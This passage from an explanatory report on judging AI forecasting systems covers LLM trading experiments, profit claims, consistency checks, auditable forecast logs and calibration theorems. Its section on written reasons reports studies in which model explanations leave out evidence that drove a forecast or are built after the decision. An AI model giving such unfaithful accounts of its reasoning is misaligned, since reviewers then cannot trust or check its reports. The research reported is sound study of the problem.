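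They also tried to make money from the forecasts. One rule was to buy $1 of whichever side a model favoured whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than five points. Selling at the next collection date lost money for all four models after the spread and fees, because prices tended to move further away from the models' forecasts. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then made its own trades while able to see the prices, and earned no significant profit either.

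Some of the models' mistakes were misreadings. One contract required more than 225 ships to pass through the Panama Canal in a week, when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three of the models gave this a probability of 43% to 60%, while the market gave it 6%. More often, the models lacked publicly available information, which accounted for nearly three times as much of the largest gaps as misreading did, according to Tao and colleagues.

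The two studies are hard to compare. Bridgewater's system ran many agents that chose their own searches, and it corrected their forecasts statistically. ForecastGym tested plain models on a fixed set of search results, mostly about sports. Its results show that a good general-purpose model with a search engine isn't enough to beat the price, but not whether the best specialised systems can.

### Trading with real money

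*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes. They made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes without human help, and all six lost money.

| Model | Return on Kalshi | Settled positions that made a profit |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 51.9% |
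| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% |

These results are weak evidence about news forecasting, because weather contracts made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. All six models are also well behind the best models of late 2026. From February the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose among all the contracts, and lost only 1.1% on average. One of them made no trades there and so lost nothing.

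The test shows how much the choice of dates matters. On 6 February, the Grok 4.20 account was up 15.5%. Five days later, it lost 9% in a few hours when several related positions lost money at the same time, and by March it was down 20%. A developer who had stopped the experiment on 6 February could have advertised the 15.5% gain after less than four weeks.

Profit also depends on skills other than forecasting. GLM-4.7 lost the least although fewer than a third of its settled positions paid off. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replays trades with the same forecasts but different rules for choosing bets, setting their size and limiting risk. Changing the rules alone materially changed the results, though the sample was modest. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), which replays recorded market data, a small language model lost 2.8% over four events. A mechanical rule that traded on recent price swings,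 without forecasting any event, gained 1.7%.

A trading profit can come from good forecasts, good trading or luck, and good forecasts can still lose money. Comparing the forecasts' log score with that of the market price is a cleaner way to judge whether to believe a published probability, because the result doesn't depend on the size of the bets.

### Profit claims by forecasting companies

The best-known reports of profits come from the companies themselves. A founder of Preseen told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Aditya Agarwal, an investor in Preseen, gives the figure as roughly $1.9 million in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (2026) and says that the co-founder Theo Summer made the money before the company existed. FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market. A founder told Astral Codex Ten that the margin was 25% for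 a portfolio built not to depend on the market's overall direction, and reported similar margins on Kalshi and Polymarket. Alexander believes these claims but allows that the stock-market result could be luck.

The Preseen figure is possible. Turning $35 into $1.9 million means multiplying it by about 54,000, which roughly 500 successive bets like the one in the table above would typically do. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation for any particular person's gain of this size. If every price were fair and trading were free, no betting strategy could have more than a one in 54,000 chance of multiplying an account that much.

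Caplan argues in Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows* that one won bet proves little but that ten wins out of ten are strong evidence of knowledge. This is reasonable for a person whose bets everyone has followed from the start, but not for a winner picked out afterwards from a crowd, because someone in a crowd is much more likely to have a spectacular record by luck than any given person is. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which language models traded cryptocurrency with their users' money, and it found no sign that the accounts as a group could predict which way prices would move. If 3,505 traders with no skill each made ten even-odds bets, three or four of them would be expected to win all ten. The others would be unlikely to raise money from investors or present their results at a conference, so people would mostly hear about the winners.

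Preseen does have a record that other people keep. Its bot won FutureEval's autumn 2025 tournament against 163 others, and in the second quarter of 2026 it won Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament with human competitors. These results make it more plausible that the bot has real skill. Agarwal writes that the company's founders have "published the receipts". That is fair for the tournaments, but he gives no account records for the Kalshi profit.

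To check a profit claim, an outsider would need exchange statements for every account the company or its founders controlled, including any they closed after losses. The statements would have to show the time, price and size of every trade, as well as deposits and withdrawals, since a later deposit can look like growth. Open positions should count at the price the owner could sell them for that day. Zhang and colleagues did this and also reconciled each account with the exchange after every round of trading.

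The outsider would also need the forecasts behind the trades, with proof of when the system made them and a note of any trade that a person chose, changed or blocked. Otherwise the profit might come from the skill of a human trader who uses AI for research. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, which makes some of this easier to check, but a company can own several wallets and show only the best one. The company could prevent this by naming its account before trading starts.

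A portfolio can beat an index by taking more risk, so stock-market profits need a further check. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* found that some language models beat an index fund in the 2026 benchmark, but none showed a significant return beyond that explained by their market exposure. Even a real profit on stocks is only indirect evidence that a system can forecast world events. As Caplan points out on Econlib, someone can be right about next year's unemployment rate and have no reason to buy shares, because share prices may already reflect that rate.

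A company that trades on its forecasts also has a reason to keep the best ones private. It could sell or publish one probability and bet on another, so even a verified profit would not show that the forecasts its readers see are reliable unless they matched the ones it bet on.

### Thin markets and trading costs

A forecaster can disagree with a market price and be unable to bet much on it. *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a test portfolio that FutureSearch ran on Kalshi. FutureSearch's largest disagreement with the market, 39 percentage points, was over whether SpaceX would make more than 12 launches. Almost nobody was offering to trade, so the company could bet only $60. It bet $4,167 on a smaller disagreement, on a contract with more trading. FutureSearch said at the time that it did not yet know whether its forecasts were accurate enough to earn a return.

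Many contracts on world events are small. The magazine Asterisk counts 2,821 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars, with $3.8 billion in total trading. The average is about $1.3 million but the median is $82,000, so a few large contracts account for most of the money. Under Kelly's rule, the bet in the earlier example is a quarter of the account. For an account of $1.9 million, that is $475,000, nearly six times all the trading in the median contract. Anyone checking Preseen's claim would want to know which markets were large enough for its later bets.

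A forecasting system can also outscore the market price more easily when trading is thin. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the Bridgewater system scored 0.075 and the price scored 0.097 (lower is better), whereas the price did better on heavily traded contracts. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from Manifold, where people bet with play money. Anyone who claims to have "beaten the market" should therefore name the market and say how much trading it had.

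Trading costs can wipe out a small advantage over the market. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between the buying and selling price is often two to five cents. With a five-cent gap around a 60-cent price, a buyer pays 62.5 cents. The expected growth from a correct belief of 70% then falls from about 2.2% to 1.2% per bet, and a bettor who correctly believes 62% has no reason to trade. A scoreboard would still give credit for the small improvement from 60% to 62%, which could matter to readers over thousands of forecasts.

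### Disputed settlements and inside information

The exchange decides who gets paid, and its decision can differ from what most people think happened. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled contracts wrongly or controversially. When traders contest a result there, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA can decide it by vote. In March 2025, Polymarket paid out as if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, before the two countries had reached one. Later that year, traders disputed whether an outfit Volodymyr Zelensky wore to a NATO summit was a suit. Several news outlets had called it one, but the contract settled as "no".

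A trader therefore has to forecast the settlement as well as the event. Suppose a contract costs 96 cents because the event is nearly certain but traders see a 4% chance of a wrong settlement. A bettor who is 99% sure of the event and ignores the settlement risk would stake three-quarters of the account under Kelly's rule. One wrong settlement would lose that stake and make the bettor's record look like terrible forecasting.

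Public scorekeepers sometimes resolve a question wrongly too, but they can correct the mistake or void the question years later, while an exchange rarely takes back its payments. An auditor could handle this by leaving the recorded profit unchanged and scoring the forecasts separately against what happened.

Inside information can produce a profit that looks like skill. In January 2026, a recently opened Polymarket account made about $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before US forces seized him. In August, Fortune's *Predictions* page reported a crackdown on insider trading at Kalshi. Automated systems that read only public sources will sometimes lose to traders with private knowledge, and these losses are weak evidence of how well the systems use the news. According to FutureSearch's *The Opportunity*, the company excludes such contracts from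 its own tests. This makes the tests fairer but gives the company more control over which questions count.

A bet can also fail to reveal what the bettor believes. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who points out that people bet to offset other risks. An airline might buy contracts on a war it considers unlikely, because the war would raise its fuel costs. This problem matters for a hedge fund with large holdings elsewhere, but hardly at all for a test account that only bets on forecasts.

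### Events without a market

Market prices are a demanding benchmark where they exist. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* describes Kalshi's own study, which found them highly accurate. But a news-forecasting system may also cover a provincial election, a regulator's ruling or a border dispute on which nobody trades. Judging the system only by bets would leave these forecasts unexamined and might discourage operators from making them. Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's similar fear that expecting scholars to bet would become a tax on ideas.

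FutureSearch argues that a method that beats Kalshi's prices deserves some trust on questions that have no market price. This is reasonable when those questions are similar to the ones the method was tested on. In the ForecastGym test, however, the models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score on standard sports contracts, and almost all of their shortfall came from other subjects. A system that made money betting on football would therefore still need to show that it can forecast political events such as coups.

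## The case for auditing the reasoning as well as the result

Scoring a forecast or settling a bet requires a known outcome, which sometimes takes years. If a system gives a 15% chance of a war over Taiwan by the end of 2030, governments and companies may want to act on that forecast now, but nobody can score it until a war starts or the deadline passes. Even after that, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 15% was right.

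Supporters of auditing want forecasters to answer for what a reviewer can check today, such as the evidence behind a forecast, the method used to turn that evidence into a number, and whether the forecast contradicts the system's other forecasts. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, in which only the results count.

### The standards for US intelligence analysts

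US intelligence agencies have had common standards of this kind since 2007. A 2004 law, passed after the September 11 attacks, required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for the quality of finished analysis, according to the office's page on the *IC Analytic Standards*. The rules are now in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which ODNI has since amended.

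The directive requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft" standards, several of which would suit an automated news forecaster. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, separate facts from assumptions, assess alternative explanations, and say how a judgment differs from earlier ones. Words for probability have fixed meanings, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 80% to 95% for "very likely". Analysts may not put "high confidence" and a probability in the same sentence, because confidence describes the basis for a judgment rather than the likelihood of the event.

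Each agency reviews its own reports against the standards. ODNI also runs reviews across the agencies and prepares the findings for Congress. Analysts who suspect political bias can complain to an ombuds.

Accuracy is one of the nine standards, and under the directive, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. But the directive doesn't require agencies to keep a track record or calculate a score. An analyst could therefore satisfy reviewers for years with well-sourced reports that turn out to be less accurate than a colleague's. How much this matters depends on whether people held accountable for their process also make better forecasts.

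### Process against outcome in a forecasting experiment

Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability could reduce biases, have no effect or make them worse. People thought most self-critically when they knew in advance that they would answer to a well-informed audience that cared about accuracy and about how they reached their judgments, and whose views they didn't know. Beck (2017) notes in an interview with Tetlock that accountability can also push people to conform to their audience's views. If an operator's reviewers all share one view of a war, the operator might therefore get forecasts that suit them.

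Most of the experiments lasted a single session and used tasks with known answers. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) followed 1,850 people through ten months of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The 137 questions included whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by a given date. Everyone first took a 90-minute course on good forecasting practice, such as starting from base rates. The researchers then randomly assigned people to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both equally.

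Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, trained forecasters from outside the experiment rated people's written explanations. The table shows the accuracy of each group's average forecast. On the 0-to-2 Brier scale used here, always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

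| What people answered for | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

The accuracy group outperformed the process group by a statistically significant but modest margin, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Individual forecasters in the two groups differed less, and the difference was not significant on one of two measures of error. They were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but those in the accuracy group did better on later ones, which suggests that they learned more from their results.

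Process accountability produced more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from the process group, 9.9% from the mixed group and 8.2% from the accuracy group. About 85% of these changes improved the reader's forecast, whichever group the explanation came from. This benefit would matter for a public forecasting system, because its readers need to decide how far to move from their own opinions.

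Chang and colleagues tested only one version of process accountability, and half of its score measured activity rather than quality. A stricter audit that checked whether each source supported the claim attached to it might have done better. The study also doesn't establish how much accountability helps compared with none. A separate group that was not held accountable did much worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for a comparable group (lower is better), but the researchers acknowledge that they did not assign people to it at random.

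The results support auditing in addition to scoring, not instead of it. Individuals in the mixed group were about as accurate as those held accountable only for accuracy, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as the process group's. The implications for software are less clear, since its developers would be the ones responding to the reviews.

### Betting against contradictions

An auditor can check whether a system's forecasts contradict each other without waiting for any outcomes. A language model usually answers each question separately, so its answers can conflict. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ask a model logically linked questions and calculate how much a bettor could win from the contradictions.

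For example, a system might give a 50% chance that the governing party will win the most seats and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't. The two probabilities add up to 110%. If the system traded on them, a bettor could sell it a contract on each outcome for a total of $1.10. Exactly one would pay out $1, so the bettor would make 10 cents whoever won.

The researchers' own measure is based on the log score. They look for the pair of consistent probabilities that beats the original pair by the largest guaranteed margin. Here that pair is about 45% and 55%.

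| Total log score on the two questions | Party wins | Party does not win |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts: 50% and 60% | −1.609 | −1.204 |
| Consistent forecasts: 44.95% and 55.05% | −1.599 | −1.194 |
| Guaranteed improvement | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The original forecasts are therefore worse than they need to be, whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if the guaranteed improvement is at least 0.01. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but their guaranteed improvement is 0.057.

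The researchers ran ten such checks on a range of language models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check more than half the time. They also compared each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score on questions that had since resolved. In the table, a positive correlation means that forecasters with larger contradictions were less accurate.

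| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions generated from news |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was the best guide to accuracy. It tests, for example, whether the probability that a government will fall and an early election will follow equals the probability that it will fall times the probability of an early election if it does. The simple negation check was unreliable, and on the news questions better scores on it went with less accurate forecasts.

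Part of the correlation probably reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a standard test of academic knowledge correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions, only a little below the correlations for the combined checks. The case for consistency checks is strongest for distant events, where nobody can calculate a Brier score yet. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

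Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a closer link between consistency and accuracy in a later test on financial forecasts. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, they asked 15 models for the probabilities of various next-day stock returns. Ranking the models by how much a bettor could win from their contradictions gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. When the researchers gave one model the company's name and a relevant headline, its forecasts became much more contradictory, which is worrying for software that reads the news.

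Not every test finds serious contradictions. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two simple checks. One tested whether a model gave bitcoin a lower chance of passing $220,000 than of passing $200,000.

### Coherent forecasts that are wrong

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still be wrong about everything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. A system that always forecasts 50% will pass the negation and rewording checks but give its readers no information. Consistency checks are therefore better at exposing bad forecasters than at identifying good ones.

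A developer can also fix the contradictions without improving the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted a model's answers to remove the contradictions a given check had found. The adjusted answers were more consistent on that check, but not reliably more consistent on others or more accurate. An auditor would therefore do well to choose the linked questions and keep them secret until the system has answered. Scoring outcomes may also improve consistency, since *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on the results of its forecasts reduces its contradictions.

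*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that improved both accuracy and consistency. For each question, the software generates related ones, such as its negation and stricter or looser versions of the same event. One model forecasts them all, and a second, trained for the purpose, reads the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revises the probabilities. On ForecastBench questions, this improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%, so the reasoning evidently contained useful information that was missing from the probabilities.

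### Keeping a log of how a forecast was built

Most forecasting systems collect evidence, discuss it in prose and then state a probability, so a reviewer can't see how much each piece of evidence counted. *WorldFork* (Wen and Gui, 2026) proposes replacing the prose with a log of possible futures. Its software turns a short description of an event into branching timelines. The log records the people and organisations involved, the probability of each branch, how each one ends, the sources used, and any probability not yet assigned to an ending. A fixed rule then turns the log into a forecast. A reviewer who doubted a 30% forecast of a coup could find the branches that contributed most to it and check their assumptions.

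In *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, Wen and Gui tested branching on 24 past events, which they masked to limit leakage. Branching improved the Brier score from 0.282, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%, to 0.214. It did better on 17 of the 24 events, but if branching made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 6.4% of the time. Wen and Gui call the results "pilot evidence" and add that masking controls leakage only partially, that they tried several comparisons, and that the confidence interval for the improvement includes zero. The scores measure only accuracy, so they can't show whether a reviewer with the log would catch a bad forecast in time.

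In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of log on many more questions. Their system, AuditForecast, starts with a base probability from a statistical model where a suitable one exists. It then lists the developments that the base probability leaves out and gives each a multiplier for the odds. In an invented example, a base probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. If one development multiplies the odds by 1.5 and another by 0.8, the odds become 0.51, or a probability of 34%. A critic who thinks the 1.5 should be 3 can recalculate the forecast and get 51%.

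With GPT-5.4, AuditForecast had a Brier score of 0.123 on Polymarket questions (lower is better), compared with 0.134 for an ordinary search agent using the same model and 0.149 for the market. These questions were about shares, cryptocurrencies and sports, so the advantage may not carry over to wars and elections.

Reading the log also exposed a mistake that a score would not have explained. Only about half of the share-price forecasts that resolved on 22 April 2026 included a ceasefire involving Iran as a factor, although it was a major cause of the market's rise and the system had often found the news. An LLM judge found that 73% of the adjustments across the share-price questions went in the right direction, but it had information about what happened afterwards and could have marked down a sensible but unlucky adjustment. Reviewing the log before the outcome is known would avoid this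 problem.

A forecast can also cite relevant sources and still be wrong. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) used software to reconstruct the causes of past events, then checked whether forecasting agents had cited relevant sources. When agents could search but did not map out causes, 64% of the sources behind their correct forecasts were relevant, compared with 62% for incorrect ones. When they also had to map out causes, the figures were 63% and 48%. The software's reconstructions were unreliable, however. Human reviewers accepted only 68% of the events they checked and rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the claim.

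### Whether the written reasons produced the number

An audit of a model's reasoning could be worthless if the reasoning didn't produce the forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested for this problem in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), using a small language model trained for forecasting. They removed news articles from the model's prompt and compared its forecasts and explanations before and after. In 23% of the cases where an article had a large effect on the forecast, removing it left the explanation unchanged. When the researchers inserted fabricated evidence instead, the explanation concealed that evidence's influence only 2.9% of the time.

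When a larger model from the same family had to answer before reasoning, its answer and confidence were mostly the same as after it had reasoned, which suggests that much of the explanation came after the decision. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the exact figures may not apply to the best forecasting systems.

Reasoning that looks clean can also hide leaked knowledge of the outcome. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) asked models to forecast past events while pretending not to know what had happened. Reasoning models' explanations showed the fewest signs of later knowledge, yet their results differed most from those of models that really didn't know.

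AuditForecast partly addresses this problem because its final probability must follow from the base probability and the multipliers. The LLM could still choose multipliers to reach a predetermined probability. An auditor can test for this by removing a piece of evidence and rerunning the forecast, which isn't possible with a human analyst who has already read the evidence. For this test, the operator would have to save the evidence behind each forecast and keep the same version of the model available.

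## The case that track records prove less than they seem to

Sceptics doubt that a track record shows how much a forecaster knows or how far anyone should trust its next forecast, though they accept that it describes past performance. Most of their arguments apply even to an operator that publishes every forecast and resolves every question fairly.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

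Suppose an auditor tests a rain forecaster by comparing the average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a rule that takes no skill and passes this test in any climate. It amounts to forecasting a 50% chance of rain on the first day, then 100% after each rainy day and 0% after each dry one. Because every forecast after the first repeats the previous day's weather, the sum of the forecasts (as numbers from 0 to 1) always differs from the number of rainy days by exactly 0.5. After 100 days, the average forecast is therefore within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain, whatever the weather has been.

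A full calibration test is stricter because it checks each stated probability separately. This forecaster would fail it as soon as a few days with a forecast of 100% stayed dry. No fixed rule is guaranteed to pass such a test. An opponent who knew the rule and controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every stated probability would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

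Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can beat even this opponent by choosing forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know the method and every past forecast, but not the result of the next random choice. Given enough days, the forecaster can bring the calibration error as close to zero as desired without knowing anything about the weather.

Foster published a simple version of the method in 1999. The forecaster uses only round probabilities (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) and records how often it rains after each. If one of these records is on target, meaning it has rained as often as forecast, the forecaster uses that probability again. Otherwise, it must have rained too often after forecasts of 0% and too seldom after forecasts of 100%, so somewhere between them there are two neighbours, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained too often after the lower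 forecast and too seldom after the higher one. The forecaster tosses a weighted coin to choose between them. Rain after a 40% forecast would make that record worse, while rain after a 50% forecast would make that record better, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right weights, the two effects nearly cancel whatever the weather, so the records can't stay far off target for long.

Good calibration is weak evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that auditors should look for expertise in the Brier score instead, because it also depends on discrimination.

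Foster and Hart also show how a program can correct another forecaster's calibration. Whenever the original forecaster says 70%, the program publishes the share of that forecaster's earlier "70%" events that happened. In the long run, the program's Brier score is at least as good as the original forecaster's would be with the calibration error removed. An operator can therefore calibrate forecasts mechanically as a last step, but this method cannot add discrimination that the original forecasts lacked.

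Foster and Hart (2026) later examined whether these results depend on using the Brier score in *Proper Calibeating*. A forecaster whose calibration error vanishes under the Brier score is also calibrated under every other proper score that has a limit on its penalties, which excludes the log score. But a forecaster can improve on a rival under the Brier score and fail to do so under another proper score, which is another reason to publish more than one score.

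### Tests that are harder to fool

Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an auditor cannot, in general, catch the coin-tosser with a cleverer test, such as checking calibration separately after wet days and after dry ones. Their theorem covers every test that uses only the published forecasts and the outcomes, and that would rarely fail someone who knew the true probabilities. If such a test passes a true expert at least 95% of the time, an impostor who knows the test but nothing about the subject can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as they like, however long the record is and whatever happens.

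Foster and Vohra (2011) use game theory to explain the reason in *Calibration*. An impostor who knew the process behind the outcomes could report the true probabilities and would rarely fail the test. So for every possible process, the impostor has a reply that passes. By the minimax theorem, there is then a single randomised strategy that does almost as well against every process, and the impostor can use it without knowing which process is at work. Drawing the test at random from a known list doesn't help, because the theorem also covers tests chosen this way.

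Some tests do resist manipulation by impostors. One type requires the forecaster to hand over a complete theory in advance, including the forecasts it would give for Wednesday after a wet Tuesday and after a dry one. The auditor can then use forecasts for histories that never happened. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that no impostor can be sure of passing. A pundit could never write down such a theory, but a saved copy of a forecasting program comes close to being one, since an auditor could feed it invented news and record its forecasts. However, Foster and Vohra warn that a test of this type may need an extremely long record before it fails an impostor.

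The theorems also set no limit on how much computing an impostor can do. In 2009 Lance Fortnow and Vohra described a test that runs quickly, but that an impostor could pass only by being able to break large numbers into their prime factors. There is no known fast way to do this on ordinary computers. An impostor's strategy may therefore exist in theory but be too slow to use.

The most practical defence is to compare rivals on the same questions. Suppose that an expert knows the true probability *p* of each event and an impostor reports *r*. Start a tally at 1. If the event happens, multiply the tally by r/p, and if it doesn't, multiply it by (1 − r)/(1 − p). The expected multiplier is

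p × r/p + (1 − p) × (1 − r)/(1 − p) = r + (1 − r) = 1

The tally's expected value therefore stays at 1, whatever strategy the impostor uses. Because the tally can't go below zero, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The logarithm of the tally is the impostor's lead over the expert in total log score, so a tally of 20 means a lead of about 3, or 300 points in all on Metaculus' head-to-head scale. An impostor whose forecasts keep differing from the expert's by a clear margin will keep falling further behind.

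Foster and Vohra describe a test of this kind, devised by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, that can use a fixed number of questions to identify which of two forecasters is informed. The test is guaranteed to work only if one of them knows the true probabilities. If neither does, both may be able to pass a test meant to find someone who does, and comparing them can only show which did better.

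Public scoreboards such as ForecastBench and Metaculus' FutureEval rank forecasters by overall accuracy, so the theorems on faking calibration do little to undermine those rankings. They do weaken the evidence of an operator that advertises only its calibration chart. A comparison can show whether a system beats the base rate, the market price or another system. This is more useful to a reader than knowing whether the system has found the true probability of a coup, which a reader rarely needs to know.

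### Whether skill carries over to other questions

A forecaster may have real skill on the questions in its record and much less on the ones that matter to its readers. Paleka and colleagues show how narrow a benchmark can be. In ForecastBench's 2024 question bank, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from ACLED, a database of armed conflicts and protests. Most of these asked whether violence in a particular place would increase. Only 335 questions, about 5%, were about politics and government. More than half of the questions taken from Polymarket were about sport.

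ForecastBench's question bank may be different today, and the benchmark does not weight its scores by the size of each source. Still, a good score on thousands of conflict counts is mainly evidence that a system can extrapolate them. Forecasting whether a coalition will survive a scandal takes other kinds of knowledge, and there is no recent series of numbers to extend.

In November 2026 Alexander listed types of question on which nobody has yet shown that AI forecasters match the best human forecasters. One is the conditional forecast, such as the chance of a stock-market crash if the Democrats win the next election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought the models were still behind top superforecasters but expected them to improve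 gradually. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to customers.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. A system might give protests a 40% chance if the government raises fuel tax and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A minister deciding on the tax cares about the 30-point difference, but only one of the two forecasts will have an outcome, and the scorekeeper has to void the other.

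Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the minister's question. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues. To isolate the effect of the win, a system could forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in who wins. No one can check the result against history, because each election has only one outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

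Good forecasting records in other subjects have failed to carry over to AI progress. Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters, who earned their reputation on geopolitics, underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than AI researchers did. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. A proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November and was found with AI.

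Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that people who were right about AI's technical progress made much weaker political forecasts. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly held up, but its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't.

Both cases are suggestive, but they are weaker evidence than the number of missed forecasts implies. Most questions about AI progress depend on how fast the whole field is moving, so someone who misjudges the pace will get many of them wrong at once. Even with well-calibrated forecasts, events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20.

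Track records are least informative about forecasts of rare and distant events. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced a dashboard on which a group of language models forecasts catastrophic risks without human involvement. The institute cites the best models' near-superforecaster accuracy as a reason to take interest in the results, but that accuracy was measured on questions that resolve within months, very few of which concern catastrophes. The institute reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. If none happens, a forecaster who said 0.3% will beat one who said 3% by only 0.0009 on the Brier score, and the outcome will favour the lower forecast by odds of only 1.03 to 1.

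Yes-or-no questions also leave out how much is at stake. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, made this argument with Philip Tetlock in a 2013 paper. A yes-or-no forecast gets the same score whether the event barely meets the threshold or far exceeds it, but real losses depend on the event's size. In an invented example, two regions each have a 10% chance of a war that kills more than 1,000 people. In the first region, such a war would kill about 2,000. In the second, it would have a 90% chance of killing 2,000 and a 10% chance of killing 500,000. A forecast of 10% is right for both regions and has the same expected score, but expected deaths are 200 in the first and 5,180 in the second.

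An operator can partly solve this problem by asking about several thresholds, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Averaging the Brier scores over many thresholds then rewards a forecaster for accuracy across the whole range of outcomes. But the highest threshold matters most and will almost never be crossed, so the record will provide the least evidence of how accurately the forecaster predicts it.

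Forecasting skill does seem to transfer somewhat from one set of questions to another. Cassi's systems, for example, have done well both on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, which have different question writers. The reasonable response to the sceptics is to make narrower claims. An operator could publish separate scores by topic, time to deadline and question type, and a reader could then look for the group of questions most like the one being forecast. If no group is similar, the system's overall score is only a weak reason to believe the forecast.

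### Judging forecasters only by disasters

Most people pay attention to forecasts after something terrible has happened. In 2009 an earthquake in L'Aquila, in central Italy, killed 309 people. Prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for failing to warn the public, and in 2012 a court sentenced each of them to six years in prison for manslaughter. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015.

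After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated the few economists and analysts who had predicted it. One was Meredith Whitney, whose 2007 warning about Citigroup had made her famous. In late 2010 she forecast that American cities and counties would default on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. Newspapers took notice because she had been right about the banks, but defaults on that scale never happened.

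*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that when people judge forecasters only by the disasters that happened, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. The table shows an invented case with 100 border crises, ten of which turn into wars. A skilled forecaster gives 20 of the crises a 40% chance of war, and eight of them become wars. The forecaster gives the other 80 a 2.5% chance, and two of them become wars.

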